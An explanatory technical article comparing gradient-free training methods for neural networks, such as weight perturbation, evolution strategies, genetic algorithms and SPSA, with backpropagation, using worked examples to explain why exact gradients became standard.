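# Gradient-free and evolutionary training of neural networks, and why gradient descent displaced it

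## Training a network with and without gradients

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units called neurons. Its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights, and training is the search for weights that make the network do a task well. Engineers trained nearly every large network in use today by gradient descent. In this method, a computer uses an algorithm called backpropagation to calculate how a slight change to each weight would affect the network's error, then shifts all the weights together in the direction that lowers the error.

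Another approach uses no calculus. It changes the weights at random, measures whether the network does better or worse, and builds on the changes that helped. In *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) trace one form of this approach, estimating slopes from differences between function values, back to the 1950s. John Holland introduced genetic algorithms in the 1970s, according to *The Basics*, a chapter of a textbook on neuroevolution (using evolutionary methods to design and train neural networks). Gradient descent became popular for neural networks only in the 1980s, according to the same textbook's *Introduction*, though researchers had conceived it much earlier.

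### A network with three weights

Suppose a network has two inputs, one hidden neuron and one output. The hidden neuron multiplies the first input by a weight w1 and the second by a weight w2, adds the two products, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. The network's output is the value passed on times a third weight, w3. If the weights are 1, 2 and 0.5 and the inputs are 2 and 1, the hidden neuron's sum is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4, and the output is 4 × 0.5 = 2. This computation from input to output is called a forward pass.

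Suppose the correct output for this example is 3. The loss is a number that measures the error, often the squared difference, here (2 − 3)² = 1. Training lowers the loss. A real task has many examples, and averaging the loss over all of them before every change to the weights would take a lot of computation, so each step uses a small random sample, called a mini-batch. The Stanford lecture *Regularization and Optimization* (Fei-Fei, Adeli and colleagues, 2026) gives 32, 64 and 128 examples as common sizes.

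The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight. The weight w3 multiplies a signal of 4, so the output rises by 4 for each unit increase in w3. The output is too low by 1, so the loss falls at a rate of 2 per unit rise in the output. Multiplying the two rates gives a slope of −8 for w3. The same reasoning gives −2 for w1 and −1 for w2. The gradient is therefore (−2, −1, −8), and a small change to w3 affects the loss eight times as much as the same change to w2.

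A gradient descent step multiplies each weight's slope by a small constant, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weight. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weights become 1.02, 2.01 and 0.58. The output rises to 2.35 and the loss drops from 1 to 0.42.

### The same network, using only the loss

The slopes can also be estimated without calculus, using only the loss. If w3 is raised from 0.5 to 0.501 and the network is run again, the loss falls from 1 to about 0.992. Dividing the change in loss by the change in w3 gives −7.98, close to the true slope of −8. Fei-Fei and colleagues teach students this procedure but advise against training with it, because it requires a separate run for every weight. They use it to check whether a program computes its gradients correctly. *Local learning for stable backpropagation-free neural network training towards physical learning* (2026) points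 out that a model with a million weights would need a million forward passes for a single gradient.

The alternative is to nudge all the weights at once. Raise w1 and w2 by 0.01 and lower w3 by 0.01. The loss goes up, from 1 to 1.051, so this was a bad direction and the opposite one is probably good. To turn this into an update, weight perturbation uses the rule

estimated gradient = [(loss with the noise − loss without it) / σ²] × noise

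where σ, the noise scale, is the standard deviation of the random change to each weight. Here σ is 0.01 and the estimate comes out at about (5.1, 5.1, −5.1). (Equal nudges keep the arithmetic short. Most methods draw each weight's noise from a bell curve.)

| | w1 | w2 | w3 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Exact gradient | −2 | −1 | −8 | |
| Weights after one gradient step | 1.02 | 2.01 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
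| Estimate from one random nudge | 5.1 | 5.1 | −5.1 | |
| Weights after one step on the estimate | 0.95 | 1.95 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

The estimate has the wrong sign for two of the three weights. The loss still falls because the sign is correct for w3, which affects the loss most, but it falls less than half as much as it did with the exact gradient. The cosine similarity between the estimated and exact gradients, which measures how closely their directions agree on a scale from −1 to 1, is about 0.35.

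Averaging the results of several nudges gives a better estimate. With nudges of equal size, there are eight ways to choose the three signs, which form four opposite pairs. If one tests a very small nudge from each pair and averages the four estimates, the errors cancel and the result is exactly (−2, −1, −8), but this takes four tests for three weights. Another refinement, the mirrored pair, tests the same noise with both signs and compares the two losses. In the example, it gives a slope of 5.00 along the chosen direction, where the one-sided test gave 5.12 and the true value is 5. This removes most of the error caused by the size of the nudge, but not the error caused by testing only one direction.

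A zeroth-order method uses only loss or reward values, without computing derivatives. Liu, Chen and colleagues reserve the term for methods that imitate gradient descent by estimating a gradient and stepping along it, and they class genetic algorithms with other derivative-free techniques. *A projection-based framework for gradient-free and parallel learning* (2025) uses the term more broadly, to include both evolution strategies and genetic algorithms. The broad sense is more useful for discussing how much computation training takes, since all these methods rely on running the network and scoring each run.

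### Four families

Weight perturbation adds random noise to all the weights and compares the loss with and without the noise on the same mini-batch. It then moves the weights in the direction of the noise if the noise lowered the loss, and in the opposite direction if it raised the loss, by an amount proportional to the change in loss.

Node perturbation adds noise to the neurons' summed inputs, such as the 4 in the example, and leaves the weights unchanged during the test. It then adjusts each neuron's incoming weights to move the sum in the same direction as the noise did if the loss improved, or in the opposite direction if the loss worsened. *Node Perturbation Can Effectively Train Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) describes this update rule.

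An evolution strategy (ES) scores a population of randomly perturbed copies of one central network. It then moves the central network in the direction of the score-weighted average of the perturbations, so poorly scoring copies also contribute by steering the update away from their perturbations.

A genetic algorithm (GA) keeps a population of networks, discards the worst, and refills the population with altered versions of the best. In an example from *Introduction*, the algorithm scores 100 sets of weights, keeps the best 20, and creates 80 new ones by mutation (random changes) and crossover (mixing the weights of two or more parents).

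Perturbing a network's neurons instead of its parameters requires fewer random numbers. *Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST* (Inoue, 2026) uses a small network for recognising handwritten digits, with 784 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and 10 outputs. This network has about 79,500 parameters (d) but only 110 neurons to perturb.

Weight perturbation and evolution strategies differ mostly in their origins and uses. Inoue also describes a version of weight perturbation that averages the estimates from several independent perturbations before each update. Apart from a subtracted baseline, its formula is the same as that of an evolution strategy with a fixed noise scale. An older form of evolution strategy keeps only the best few candidates, which makes it closer to a genetic algorithm. A genetic algorithm uses scores only to choose which networks survive and breed,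 and doesn't estimate a slope.

### Gradient-free and backpropagation-free

"Gradient-free" and "backpropagation-free" have different meanings, though writers often use them as synonyms. Gradient-free training never computes a derivative. Backpropagation-free training does not send error derivatives backward through the whole network, but it may compute derivatives in some other way.

Forward-mode differentiation is one of these. It carries derivatives along with the signals during a forward pass and returns the exact slope of the loss along one chosen direction. In the three-weight network, with the direction used above, it would return exactly 5. Multiplying that slope by the direction gives a forward gradient, which closely resembles a weight perturbation estimate and likewise contains no information about other directions. But it requires a differentiable network. Liu, Lang and colleagues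 (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers have underrated zeroth-order methods, and they recommend the forward gradient as a diagnostic. If it can train a network on some task and a zeroth-order method cannot, the problem probably lies in the zeroth-order method rather than the task.

Local learning rules, another group, give each layer its own objective, so no error signal has to cross the whole network. The best-known is Forward-Forward, which Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2022. According to *NoProp* (2025), it replaces the forward and backward passes with two forward passes, one on images with correct labels and one on images with wrong labels. Each layer still relies on derivatives and gradient descent, as *Local learning for stable backpropagation-free neural network training towards physical learning* notes, so the method is not gradient-free. The same paper replaces those derivatives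 with random perturbations, which combines local learning with random trials. Apart from such hybrids, forward-mode and local methods fall outside the comparison between exact gradients and random trials.

### Rewards, and language models

Reinforcement learning deals with tasks that have no correct output to compare against. A network called the policy receives an observation and returns an action, the environment changes in response, and this repeats until the episode ends. The environment also returns rewards, and training tries to raise their total. *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution*, from the same textbook, uses a simulated two-legged walker whose policy takes 24 sensor readings and returns the torques for 4 motors. The reward is mainly the distance covered, minus a small penalty for motor effort. Backpropagation can differentiate the policy, but the reward also depends on the ground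 and on everything that happened after each action, and it is hard to tell which of several hundred actions caused a fall. Policy gradient methods deal with this by sampling actions and making those that led to reward more likely. Evolution strategies and genetic algorithms need only the episode's total reward.

Language models are trained in two stages. In pretraining, the model starts from random weights and learns to predict each next word or word fragment in a very large amount of text. The loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually followed, and the whole calculation is differentiable. Fine-tuning then adjusts the trained model for particular tasks. It may use more text, or it may use a reward, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct, which makes it a form of reinforcement learning. GRPO, a policy gradient method widely used for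 this, scores each answer against other answers to the same question. A zeroth-order method faces quite different problems in the two stages. Liu, Lang and colleagues date the current wave of interest to 2023, when researchers began fine-tuning large models without a backward pass to save memory. They write that training from scratch without gradients has mostly been limited to small networks.

### Why the more demanding method won

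Gradient descent requires every operation between the weights and the loss to have a usable derivative, and the computer must have access to all of those operations. A zeroth-order method requires only running the network and scoring the result, so it applies to strictly more problems. Gradient descent nevertheless became the standard method.

The usual explanation is that a backward pass provides more information than a random trial. A forward pass with randomly perturbed weights returns one number to guide the adjustment of d weights, while a backward pass returns d numbers and takes about as much compute as a few forward passes. If this explanation is complete, the disadvantage of random trials should grow with network size, and the textbook page *Random search* concludes that poor scaling rules the method out for many modern applications. Liu, Lang and colleagues call the growth of the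 estimator's variance with d a fundamental bottleneck, but they attribute much of the problem to perturbing every weight independently. Their argument depends on the effective dimension, the number of directions that matter for the loss, which may be far smaller than d. If it is small, and a method can find those directions with little compute, then d overstates the difficulty. It is much less clear whether this holds for a network starting from random weights, or only for one that gradient descent has already trained.

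Disputes in this field often come from people comparing methods by different measures, such as total computation, elapsed time or amount of data. Total computation is the number of operations that all the machines perform together. Elapsed time is how long training takes, and a thousand machines testing a thousand perturbed networks at once can shorten it greatly without reducing total computation. In reinforcement learning, the amount of data means the number of episodes, which may be very easy to collect in a simulator and very hard to collect on a physical robot. Inoue similarly distinguishes between comparing weight perturbation at equal numbers of updates, equal passes through the data and equal running time. Gradient descent could need less total computation and still take longer than a method that spreads better over many machines.

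## Backpropagation and what an exact gradient costs

The chain rule of calculus multiplies rates of change along a path. Backpropagation applies it in an order that avoids repeating any part of the calculation. The three-weight network has a single hidden neuron and few intermediate results to reuse, so the example below adds a second hidden neuron and a second output.

### One backward pass through eight weights

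The inputs are still 2 and 1, and the hidden neuron with weights 1 and 2 is now called A. A second hidden neuron, B, has weights 1 and −1. Output 1 is 0.5 times A's signal plus 1 times B's signal. Output 2 is 1 times A's signal minus 2 times B's signal.

In the forward pass, A's signal is 4 and B's is 2 − 1 = 1. Output 1 is 2 + 1 = 3 and output 2 is 4 − 2 = 2. If the correct outputs are 2 and 3, the network is off by 1 on each, and the loss (the sum of the squared errors) is 2.

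The backward pass starts at the loss, which changes at a rate of 2 × (3 − 2) = 2 per unit of output 1 and 2 × (2 − 3) = −2 per unit of output 2. A's signal affects the loss through both outputs, so its slope adds the two routes, 2 × 0.5 + (−2) × 1 = −1. B's slope is 2 × 1 + (−2) × (−2) = 6. If either neuron's sum had been negative, its signal would have been zero, and so would its slope.

Each weight's slope is now the signal that entered the weight multiplied by the slope at the neuron or output that the weight feeds, and the computer already has both numbers.

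| Weight | Value | Signal entering it | Slope where it leads | Slope of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 to A | 1 | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| Input 2 to A | 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Input 1 to B | 1 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Input 2 to B | −1 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| A to output 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| B to output 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| A to output 2 | 1 | 4 | −2 | −8 |
| B to output 2 | −2 | 1 | −2 | −2 |

B's slope of 6 is used to calculate the gradients for both of its incoming weights, and it would be reused in the same way for a thousand. Tracing every route from every weight to the loss separately would repeat the same products many times. Griewank (2012) notes in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* that this effort typically grows exponentially with the depth of the calculation.

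A gradient step with a learning rate of 0.01 lowers the loss from 2 to 0.15. Excluding the loss, the forward pass takes 8 multiplications and the backward pass takes 12, for a total of 20. Nudging the weights one at a time would take nine forward passes, or 72 multiplications, and give only approximate slopes.

### The cheap gradient result

Baur and Strassen (1983), in *The Complexity of Partial Derivatives*, proved that this efficiency extends to any function that a computer can evaluate by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Suppose that evaluating the function takes A additions or subtractions, S multiplications by constants, and M other multiplications or divisions. Then computing the function and all its derivatives together takes at most 2A + M additions or subtractions, 2S multiplications by constants, and 3M other multiplications or divisions. That is at most four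 times as many operations as the function alone takes, or three times as many if only the M operations are counted. Neither multiple depends on the number of variables.

The inputs to the eight-weight network are constants, so its first layer uses four multiplications by constants. The second layer multiplies two variables four times. The theorem therefore allows at most 2 × 4 + 3 × 4 = 20 multiplications, the number used in the worked example.

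Other sources give other constants because they permit different operations or count them differently. Griewank (1989), in *On Automatic Differentiation*, put the limit at five times the work of evaluating the function. Kakade, in *Auto-Differentiation and Computation Graphs*, sketches a proof of the factor of five for programs that also use functions such as sine and exponential, provided that the derivative of each takes at most five times as long to compute as the function itself. According to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), the constant is always below 6 and typically between 2 and 3. Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026), in *How to Look Inside the Black Box*, describe a version that Kim, Nesterov and Cherkassky proved in 1984 for any fixed library of elementary operations whose derivatives take little work to compute. Its constant depends only on the library.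 Gasnikov and colleagues warn against comparing it with Baur and Strassen's factor of three, which ignores some of the arithmetic.

The proof treats a program as a list of small steps, each of which combines a few earlier numbers. The backward pass goes through the steps in reverse order. For each input to a step, it computes the local slope and does one multiplication and one addition. The local slope usually takes little extra work because the forward pass has already computed the values it depends on. For the product of u and v, for example, the two slopes are v and u. The backward work for each step is at most a fixed multiple of the forward work, so the whole backward pass takes at most that multiple of the work of the forward pass.

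Gasnikov and colleagues illustrate this with the product of n numbers. For 1,000 numbers, the product takes 999 multiplications. Computing each derivative separately would take about a million in total, because each is a product of the other 999 numbers. Backpropagation computes the product and all 1,000 derivatives in about 3,000.

The result requires the function to return a single number. Griewank stresses that there is no equivalent for functions with many outputs, since the amount of computation can grow in proportion to the number of outputs. Training meets the single-output condition because the loss averages the errors on all the examples into one number.

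### Three forward passes

A dense layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, because every input connects to every output. On a batch of 128 examples, the forward pass performs one multiplication and one addition per weight per example, or 256 million operations. The backward pass performs two matrix multiplications of the same size, one for the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and one for its gradient with respect to the layer's inputs, which the previous layer needs. These take 512 million operations, so computing the gradient, including the forward pass, takes three times as many operations as the forward pass alone.

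According to *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model, this count is the source of a common rule of thumb that training a language model takes six operations per parameter for each token (word or word fragment) in the text. Baur and Strassen's bound gives the same factor of three if additions and multiplications are equal in number, as in a dense layer.

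The research group Epoch AI calculated ratios of backward to forward computation between 1:1 and 3:1, and operation counts from a profiler broadly confirmed them. The first layer has a ratio of 1:1 because no earlier layer needs a gradient from it. Very small batches can push the ratio towards 3:1 because updating the weights is then a noticeable share of the work. Deep networks with large batches have ratios close to 2:1.

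Estimating the gradient by finite differences, nudging one weight at a time, takes d + 1 forward passes for d weights, or 2d if each weight is nudged both up and down by the same amount.

| Weights (d) | Forward passes, one-sided | Forward passes, mirrored | Backpropagation, in forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 2,000 | about 3 |
| 1 million | 1,000,001 | 2 million | about 3 |
| 1 billion | 1,000,000,001 | 2 billion | about 3 |

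If a forward pass of the billion-weight network took a tenth of a second, the one-sided method would need more than three years to compute a single gradient, while backpropagation would need about a third of a second. The forward pass also takes more operations as a dense network grows, so the total number of operations for finite differences rises with the square of d.

Finite differences are also inexact. A large nudge introduces error from the curvature of the loss, and a very small one introduces rounding error. In 1982 the mathematician Phil Wolfe complained, in a passage that Griewank quotes, about the common misconception that every gradient takes d + 1 forward passes. He wrote that computing a function and its gradient together usually takes about 1.5 times as much computation as the function alone.

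### Forward mode and reverse mode

Backpropagation is a case of reverse-mode differentiation. Forward mode applies the same chain rule from the inputs towards the loss, so each pass gives only one directional slope. For the direction that raises all eight weights equally, forward mode would return 15, the sum of the eight slopes in the table. Many other gradients have the same sum. Recovering all eight slopes would take eight passes, one for each weight.

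For a function with n inputs and m outputs, the computation needed for all the derivatives is proportional to n in forward mode and to m in reverse mode. A network in training has a very large number of weights and one loss, the best possible case for reverse mode. Forward mode is better for functions with few inputs and many outputs. A single forward-mode pass also uses fewer computing resources than a reverse-mode pass, according to *Gradients without Backpropagation* (2022), because reverse mode must keep a record of the forward pass.

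### How backpropagation became the standard

Several people found the method independently. Griewank traces one line of work to Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student who thought of it in 1970 as a way to estimate rounding errors. He did not promote it as an efficient way to compute gradients, and few people noticed. Bernt Speelpenning reached it in 1980 through work on compilers, and Paul Werbos studied it with neural networks in mind. Griewank rediscovered it in 1987, after a colleague asked for an example of a function whose gradient necessarily required much more computation than the function itself.

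Backpropagation's popularity in machine learning dates mainly from a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, according to *Automatic Differentiation* (2015). They showed that hidden neurons trained with backpropagation could learn to represent useful features of a task without anyone specifying those features in advance.

Software later removed much of the labour. Libraries such as PyTorch record the operations in a forward pass and work out the backward pass from them, so a researcher can change a network without deriving its gradient by hand. Kakade credits this with making it much easier to experiment with richer models. The method also suits modern chips, since both passes consist mostly of matrix multiplications. As the matrices get bigger, the arithmetic grows faster than the amount of data to move, which keeps the processors busy. (Training on several machines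 adds the cost of sending gradients between them.)

### What backpropagation requires in return

Backpropagation's largest burden is memory. In the example, the backward pass needed A's signal of 4 again to compute the slopes 8 and −8, so the computer had to store it. Such signals are called activations. A program that only runs a network forward can discard each layer's activations as soon as the next layers have used them. Qin and Huang (2026), in *Backpropagation-Free Trunk Training via the Split Forward Gradients*, estimate that a language model with 32 layers, processing eight texts of 4,096 tokens each, holds about 69 gigabytes of activations. Even without the weights, that nearly fills an 80-gigabyte accelerator. *How To Scale Your Model* gives 84 terabytes for a much larger model and a batch of 4 million tokens.

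Checkpointing saves memory by storing only some activations and recomputing the rest during the backward pass. Storing only the input to each block of layers requires roughly one extra forward pass, so the gradient takes as much computation as four forward passes instead of three. Both *Cosmos 3* (2026) and *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) give this increase of about 33%. Storing a few well-chosen activations as well avoids some of the recomputation. *Cosmos 3* describes a policy that favours storing the outputs of attention, the operation that relates the tokens of a text to one another, because they take a lot of computation to reproduce but little memory to store. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *TapeSAC*, automated the choice and shortened training steps by 6.3% and 13.9% on two large language models, compared with full recomputation. Ahmed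 and Oyallon (2026), in *Know What You Need*, recompute activations only approximately. On a model with 488 million parameters, they redid two-thirds of the work in the affected layers, and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 1.2% to 2.5%.

Memory is still a limit today. Ren and colleagues write that large models need checkpointing even after engineers have split the work across many processors. But getting around the limit takes at most about a third more computation in the dense case, which is tiny next to the computation finite differences require. The memory limit matters most to people fine-tuning a model on hardware that can barely hold it.

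Backpropagation also needs operations with usable derivatives. The usual hidden neuron has a kink at zero, where the slope is undefined, so a program has to pick a value, and the result can be wrong. Gasnikov and colleagues give the example of |t| − |t|, which is always zero. At t = 0, a program that picks a slope of 1 for the first |t| and −1 for the second will compute a total slope of 2. In practice such kinks do little harm. Gasnikov and colleagues cite a proof that gradient descent on random samples still converges with the slopes that software libraries return, and *On the complexity of nonsmooth automatic differentiation* (2022) extends the bounds on computation to programs with kinks. The serious cases are those with no program available to differentiate, such as a physical measurement or someone else's simulation software.

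Numerical precision is a milder constraint. Chips work faster on numbers with fewer bits, but rounding errors in the gradient can build up over a long run if they tend in one direction. Backpropagation still works at a useful scale with most layers in 4-bit numbers. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, trained two language models on a trillion tokens each, mostly in a 4-bit format. The final training losses were within 1.2% and 0.81% of those from 16-bit training. They had to keep the last 15% of each network in 16-bit numbers. When they put every layer of the smaller model into 4 bits, training broke down after about 300 billion tokens. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) also kept sensitive layers in higher precision while training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens.

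Finally, the backward pass has to use the same weights as the forward pass. In the example, the slopes for A and B came from multiplying by 0.5, 1, 1 and −2, the weights that had carried their signals forward. A digital chip only has to read the same numbers from memory again. The requirement is a problem for theories of learning in the brain, where, as Qin and Huang note, researchers consider such a symmetrical return path implausible. It is also a problem for optical and analog accelerators, which pass light or electrical signals through a physical device. They use very little energy for the forward pass, but backpropagation requires either sending signals through the device in reverse and measuring them inside it, or an accurate digital copy of the device. Without either, an engineer can still perturb the device and measure how its output changes.

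## Random changes to the weights

How well weight perturbation works depends on how much noise the random weight changes add to the gradient estimate and how that noise affects learning. Both can be calculated exactly in simple cases.

### The two-point estimator

Most current versions test each random change twice, once added to the weights and once subtracted from them. One step for a network with d weights goes as follows.

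1. Draw a list v of d random numbers, one for each weight, usually from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 (a Gaussian distribution).
2. Measure the loss L with the weights at w + σv, and again at w − σv, on the same mini-batch.
3. Divide the difference between the two losses by 2σ. This gives the slope of the loss along v.
4. Multiply every entry of v by that slope. The result is the estimated gradient, and the weights move against it as in ordinary gradient descent.

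In one line,

estimated gradient = [L(w + σv) − L(w − σv)] / 2σ × v

When σ is small, the two losses are approximately

L(w + σv) ≈ L(w) + σ(g·v) + σ²c

L(w − σv) ≈ L(w) − σ(g·v) + σ²c

where g is the true gradient, g·v is the sum of each slope times the matching entry of v, and c depends on how the loss curves along v. Subtracting leaves 2σ(g·v), so the estimate is (g·v)v, with an error that shrinks as σ². In the three-weight network, the direction tested earlier gives (5, 5, −5).

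A single estimate can be badly wrong, but the average over many random directions approaches the true gradient. The first entry of the estimate (g·v)v is g1v1² plus cross terms such as g2v1v2 and g3v1v3. The average of v1² is 1, and each cross term averages to 0 because its two random numbers are independent and have mean 0. The first entry therefore averages to g1, and the same holds for every other entry. This is the proof in *Gradients without Backpropagation*. It requires independent random numbers, which are harder to produce on a chip than in software.

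With a larger σ, the average is the gradient of a smoothed loss, whose value at each point is the average loss of the points around it. Inoue notes that testing more directions makes the estimate less random but does not remove the error from smoothing.

### How noisy one estimate is

The cross terms average to zero, but every individual estimate contains them, with d − 1 in each entry. Splitting v into a part along g and a part at right angles to it shows how much they lengthen the estimate. The part along g is a single bell-curve number, a. The rest has d − 1 independent entries, and r is its squared length. The slope g·v is a times the length of g, so the squared length of the estimate is a²(a² + r) times the squared length of g. On average, a⁴ is 3, a² is 1 and r is d − 1, so the squared length of the estimate averages 3 + (d − 1) = d + 2 times that of the true gradient.

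Almost all of the extra length is perpendicular to the true gradient g. The estimate from one random direction has an average squared error of d + 1 times the squared length of g, and averaging over n independent directions divides this error by n. The squared length of the averaged estimate is therefore, on average, 1 + (d + 1)/n times that of g.

Random signs, +1 or −1 for each weight, do slightly better. The squared length of v is then always d, so the factor is d instead of d + 2. In the three-weight network, the four opposite pairs of signs give estimates with squared lengths of 363, 75, 243 and 147. Their average is 207, three times the gradient's squared length of 69. *Can Forward Gradient Match Backpropagation?* (2023) cites a proof by Belouze that random signs give the best unbiased estimate of this kind, although the advantage is negligible in a large network.

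After averaging many directions, the part of the estimate along g is close to its correct length, and the squared length of the sideways part is about d/n times that of g. By the Pythagorean theorem, the cosine similarity is then about √(n/(n + d)). A single direction needs a separate calculation because the estimate lies exactly along v or its opposite. Its cosine is the size of a divided by the length of v. The size of a averages √(2/π), or about 0.8, and v has a length of about √d, so the cosine is about √(2/(πd)). Ma, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating LLM Pretraining with Zeroth-Order Curvature on Idle Serving Compute*, found values close to this on a language model with 355 million weights.

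For a network with 10,000 weights, the formulas give:

| Directions averaged (n) | Forward passes | Cosine similarity | Angle from the true gradient | Typical length, relative to the true gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.008 | 89.5° | 100 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.10 | 84° | 10 |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 0.71 | 45° | 1.4 |
| Backpropagation | about 3 | 1 | 0° | 1 |

The third row compares poorly even with finite differences. That method also takes 20,000 forward passes, to nudge each of the 10,000 weights up and down, but it gives an almost exact gradient. Random directions overlap, so 10,000 of them cover some parts of the space several times and others hardly at all. However, they allow the weights to be updated after the first pair of tests, without waiting for the other 9,999.

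### What the noise does to learning

When σ is small, the estimate is (g·v)v. Its dot product with the gradient g is (g·v)², which cannot be negative, so the angle between the two never exceeds 90°. A short enough step against the estimate therefore never raises the loss, but the step has to be very short.

Suppose the loss is a round bowl that curves equally in every direction, with curvature h. A step with learning rate η along an estimate G changes the loss, on average, by

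−η|g|² + ½hη² × (average of |G|²)

where |g| is the length of g. The first term is the gain from going downhill. Noise does not change it, because the estimate is right on average. The second term is the penalty for moving a long way on a curved surface, and it grows with the squared length of the estimate. Noise multiplies that squared length by C = 1 + (d + 1)/n.

The best learning rate is 1/(hC), and a step at that rate removes a fraction 1/C of the remaining loss. With an exact gradient, C is 1 and a single step reaches the minimum. A noisy estimate makes both the best learning rate and the progress per step C times smaller. At learning rates above twice the best one, the loss rises on average.

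With 10,000 weights, testing one direction per step removes 0.01% of the remaining loss. Testing 100 directions per step removes 1%, and testing 10,000 removes half. Halving the loss takes about 14,000 forward passes with one or 100 directions per step, and 20,000 with 10,000 directions. Averaging over more directions reduces the number of steps but not the total computation, so it mainly helps people who can run many tests at once.

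Unlike the bowl, real losses curve much more in some directions than in others, so gradient descent needs many steps too. The penalty for noise then depends on the total curvature over all directions, and weights along which the loss hardly curves add little to it. A small effective dimension could therefore make the penalty much smaller than d.

In Inoue's experiments with the 79,500-parameter digit network, weight perturbation classified 90.2% of test images correctly after ten passes through the training images, and backpropagation 97.4%. With batches of 4,000 images, weight perturbation eventually reached about 96.8% by the end of a run of roughly 450,000 updates, or 30,000 passes through the data. Counting two forward passes per update for weight perturbation and the equivalent of three for backpropagation, that run took about 2,000 times as much computation as the ten passes of backpropagation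 and was slightly less accurate. The figure is rough because the two runs used different settings, but it is far below the tens of thousands expected from the round bowl for a network of this size.

Deeper networks did even worse. One with five hidden layers reached only 73.1% accuracy in ten passes, and in a longer run with batches of 4,000 its accuracy rose and then collapsed. Smaller learning rates and averaging several perturbations made such networks more stable, but the networks did not match backpropagation within the training time Inoue allowed.

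### Simultaneous perturbation

Spall's *Multivariate stochastic approximation using a simultaneous perturbation gradient approximation* (1992) gave the two-point method its best-known general form, simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), for problems where only noisy measurements of the loss are available. SPSA differs from the estimator above only in dividing the difference in loss by each entry of v instead of multiplying. With random signs, both give the same result, since dividing by −1 is the same as multiplying by −1. With a bell curve, some entries fall very close to zero, and dividing by them produces enormous estimates, so Spall's conditions for convergence exclude bell-curve noise.

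Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) was attractive because it needs only two measurements per step, however many variables there are. *An Overview of the Simultaneous Perturbation Method for Efficient Optimization* (Spall, 1998) describes a simulated wastewater plant controlled by a neural network with 412 weights. SPSA used 2 measurements per step and finite differences used 824, so over 80 steps they used 160 and 65,920. After the first few steps, the two methods had reached similar losses.

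Spall concluded from such cases and from the theory that one random change to all the variables at once is as informative for optimisation as changing each of them in turn. His result applies to the late stage of a search with noisy measurements, when measurement error dominates. In the round bowl, the noise that slows learning in proportion to d comes from choosing a random direction. That noise is proportional to the gradient, so it fades as the search nears a minimum. Errors in measuring the loss persist, and they affect each entry of the estimate about equally under both methods. The result is less relevant to network training, which usually compares both losses on the same mini-batch, removing much of the measurement error, and makes most of its progress while the gradient is still large.

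Spall advised that when a gradient is conveniently and reliably available, it is generally better to use it than SPSA. Much of his overview concerns problems that have no usable gradient, such as timing the traffic lights across a city. Nobody has an accurate formula for how traffic responds, but a controller can change all the timings slightly and measure the flow. Spall estimated that this would cut the time needed to find good timings from years or decades to several months.

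### Analog chips

Analog neural network chips had the same problem, because they had no built-in return path for errors. Jabri and Flower (1992), in *Weight Perturbation*, argued that adding backpropagation to such a chip took too much hardware and that measuring the gradient directly required the least. Manufacturing also leaves every chip slightly different from its design, and a measured gradient accounts for those differences, while one calculated from the design does not.

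Jabri and Flower changed one weight at a time. *A Parallel Gradient Descent Method for Learning in Analog VLSI Neural Networks*, from the same period, argued that this wastes the chip's main advantage, which is that all its weights work in parallel. Learning would take the same order of magnitude of time as a simulation on a serial computer. The alternative was to perturb all the weights together. The chip then broadcasts only one number, the change in loss, and the circuit at each weight multiplies it by that weight's own perturbation.

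In 1992, Cauwenberghs analysed this version in *A Fast Stochastic Error-Descent Algorithm for Supervised Learning and Optimization* and estimated that it would learn more slowly than gradient descent by a factor of the square root of the number of weights. Changing one weight at a time is slower by the full number of weights. The estimated slowdown is smaller than the one on the round bowl. The estimate assumes that an update is safe if it is no longer than the longest safe update of gradient descent. This assumption fails on the round bowl, where a step as long as the whole distance to the bottom, in a direction almost at right angles to it, roughly doubles the loss. In Cauwenberghs's simulations, though, a recurrent network (one whose signals feed back into it) learned to trace a figure of eight within 4,000 rounds of training in every run, at the same average speed as with an exact gradient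 at an equal effective learning rate.

The hardware stayed very small. In *A Learning Analog Neural Network Chip with Continuous-Time Recurrent Dynamics*, Cauwenberghs used random perturbation to train an analog chip with six neurons and 42 adjustable parameters to produce periodic signals. Interest then moved to digital designs.

### Multiplexed gradient descent

Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have since revived the idea for newer analog devices. *Multiplexed gradient descent* (2023) describes the basic scheme. Every parameter of the chip constantly varies by a small amount in its own pattern, such as a sine wave at its own frequency, and the loss varies in response. Each parameter's circuit multiplies the change in loss by that parameter's pattern and adds up the results over time, which separates its effect from the others, much as a radio picks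 out one station. The longer the circuit adds, the closer the total comes to the true gradient. If the patterns are random signs and the parameters are updated after every change, the scheme is ordinary weight perturbation.

Oripov, Dienstfrey and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling of hardware-compatible perturbative training algorithms*, studied how training time grows with network size. They simulated networks with six convolutional layers (layers that apply the same small filter across an image) and three dense layers, trained to sort pictures of clothing into ten classes. They varied the number of parameters more than a thousandfold by widening the layers, kept the rest of the design fixed, and measured two durations for each network.

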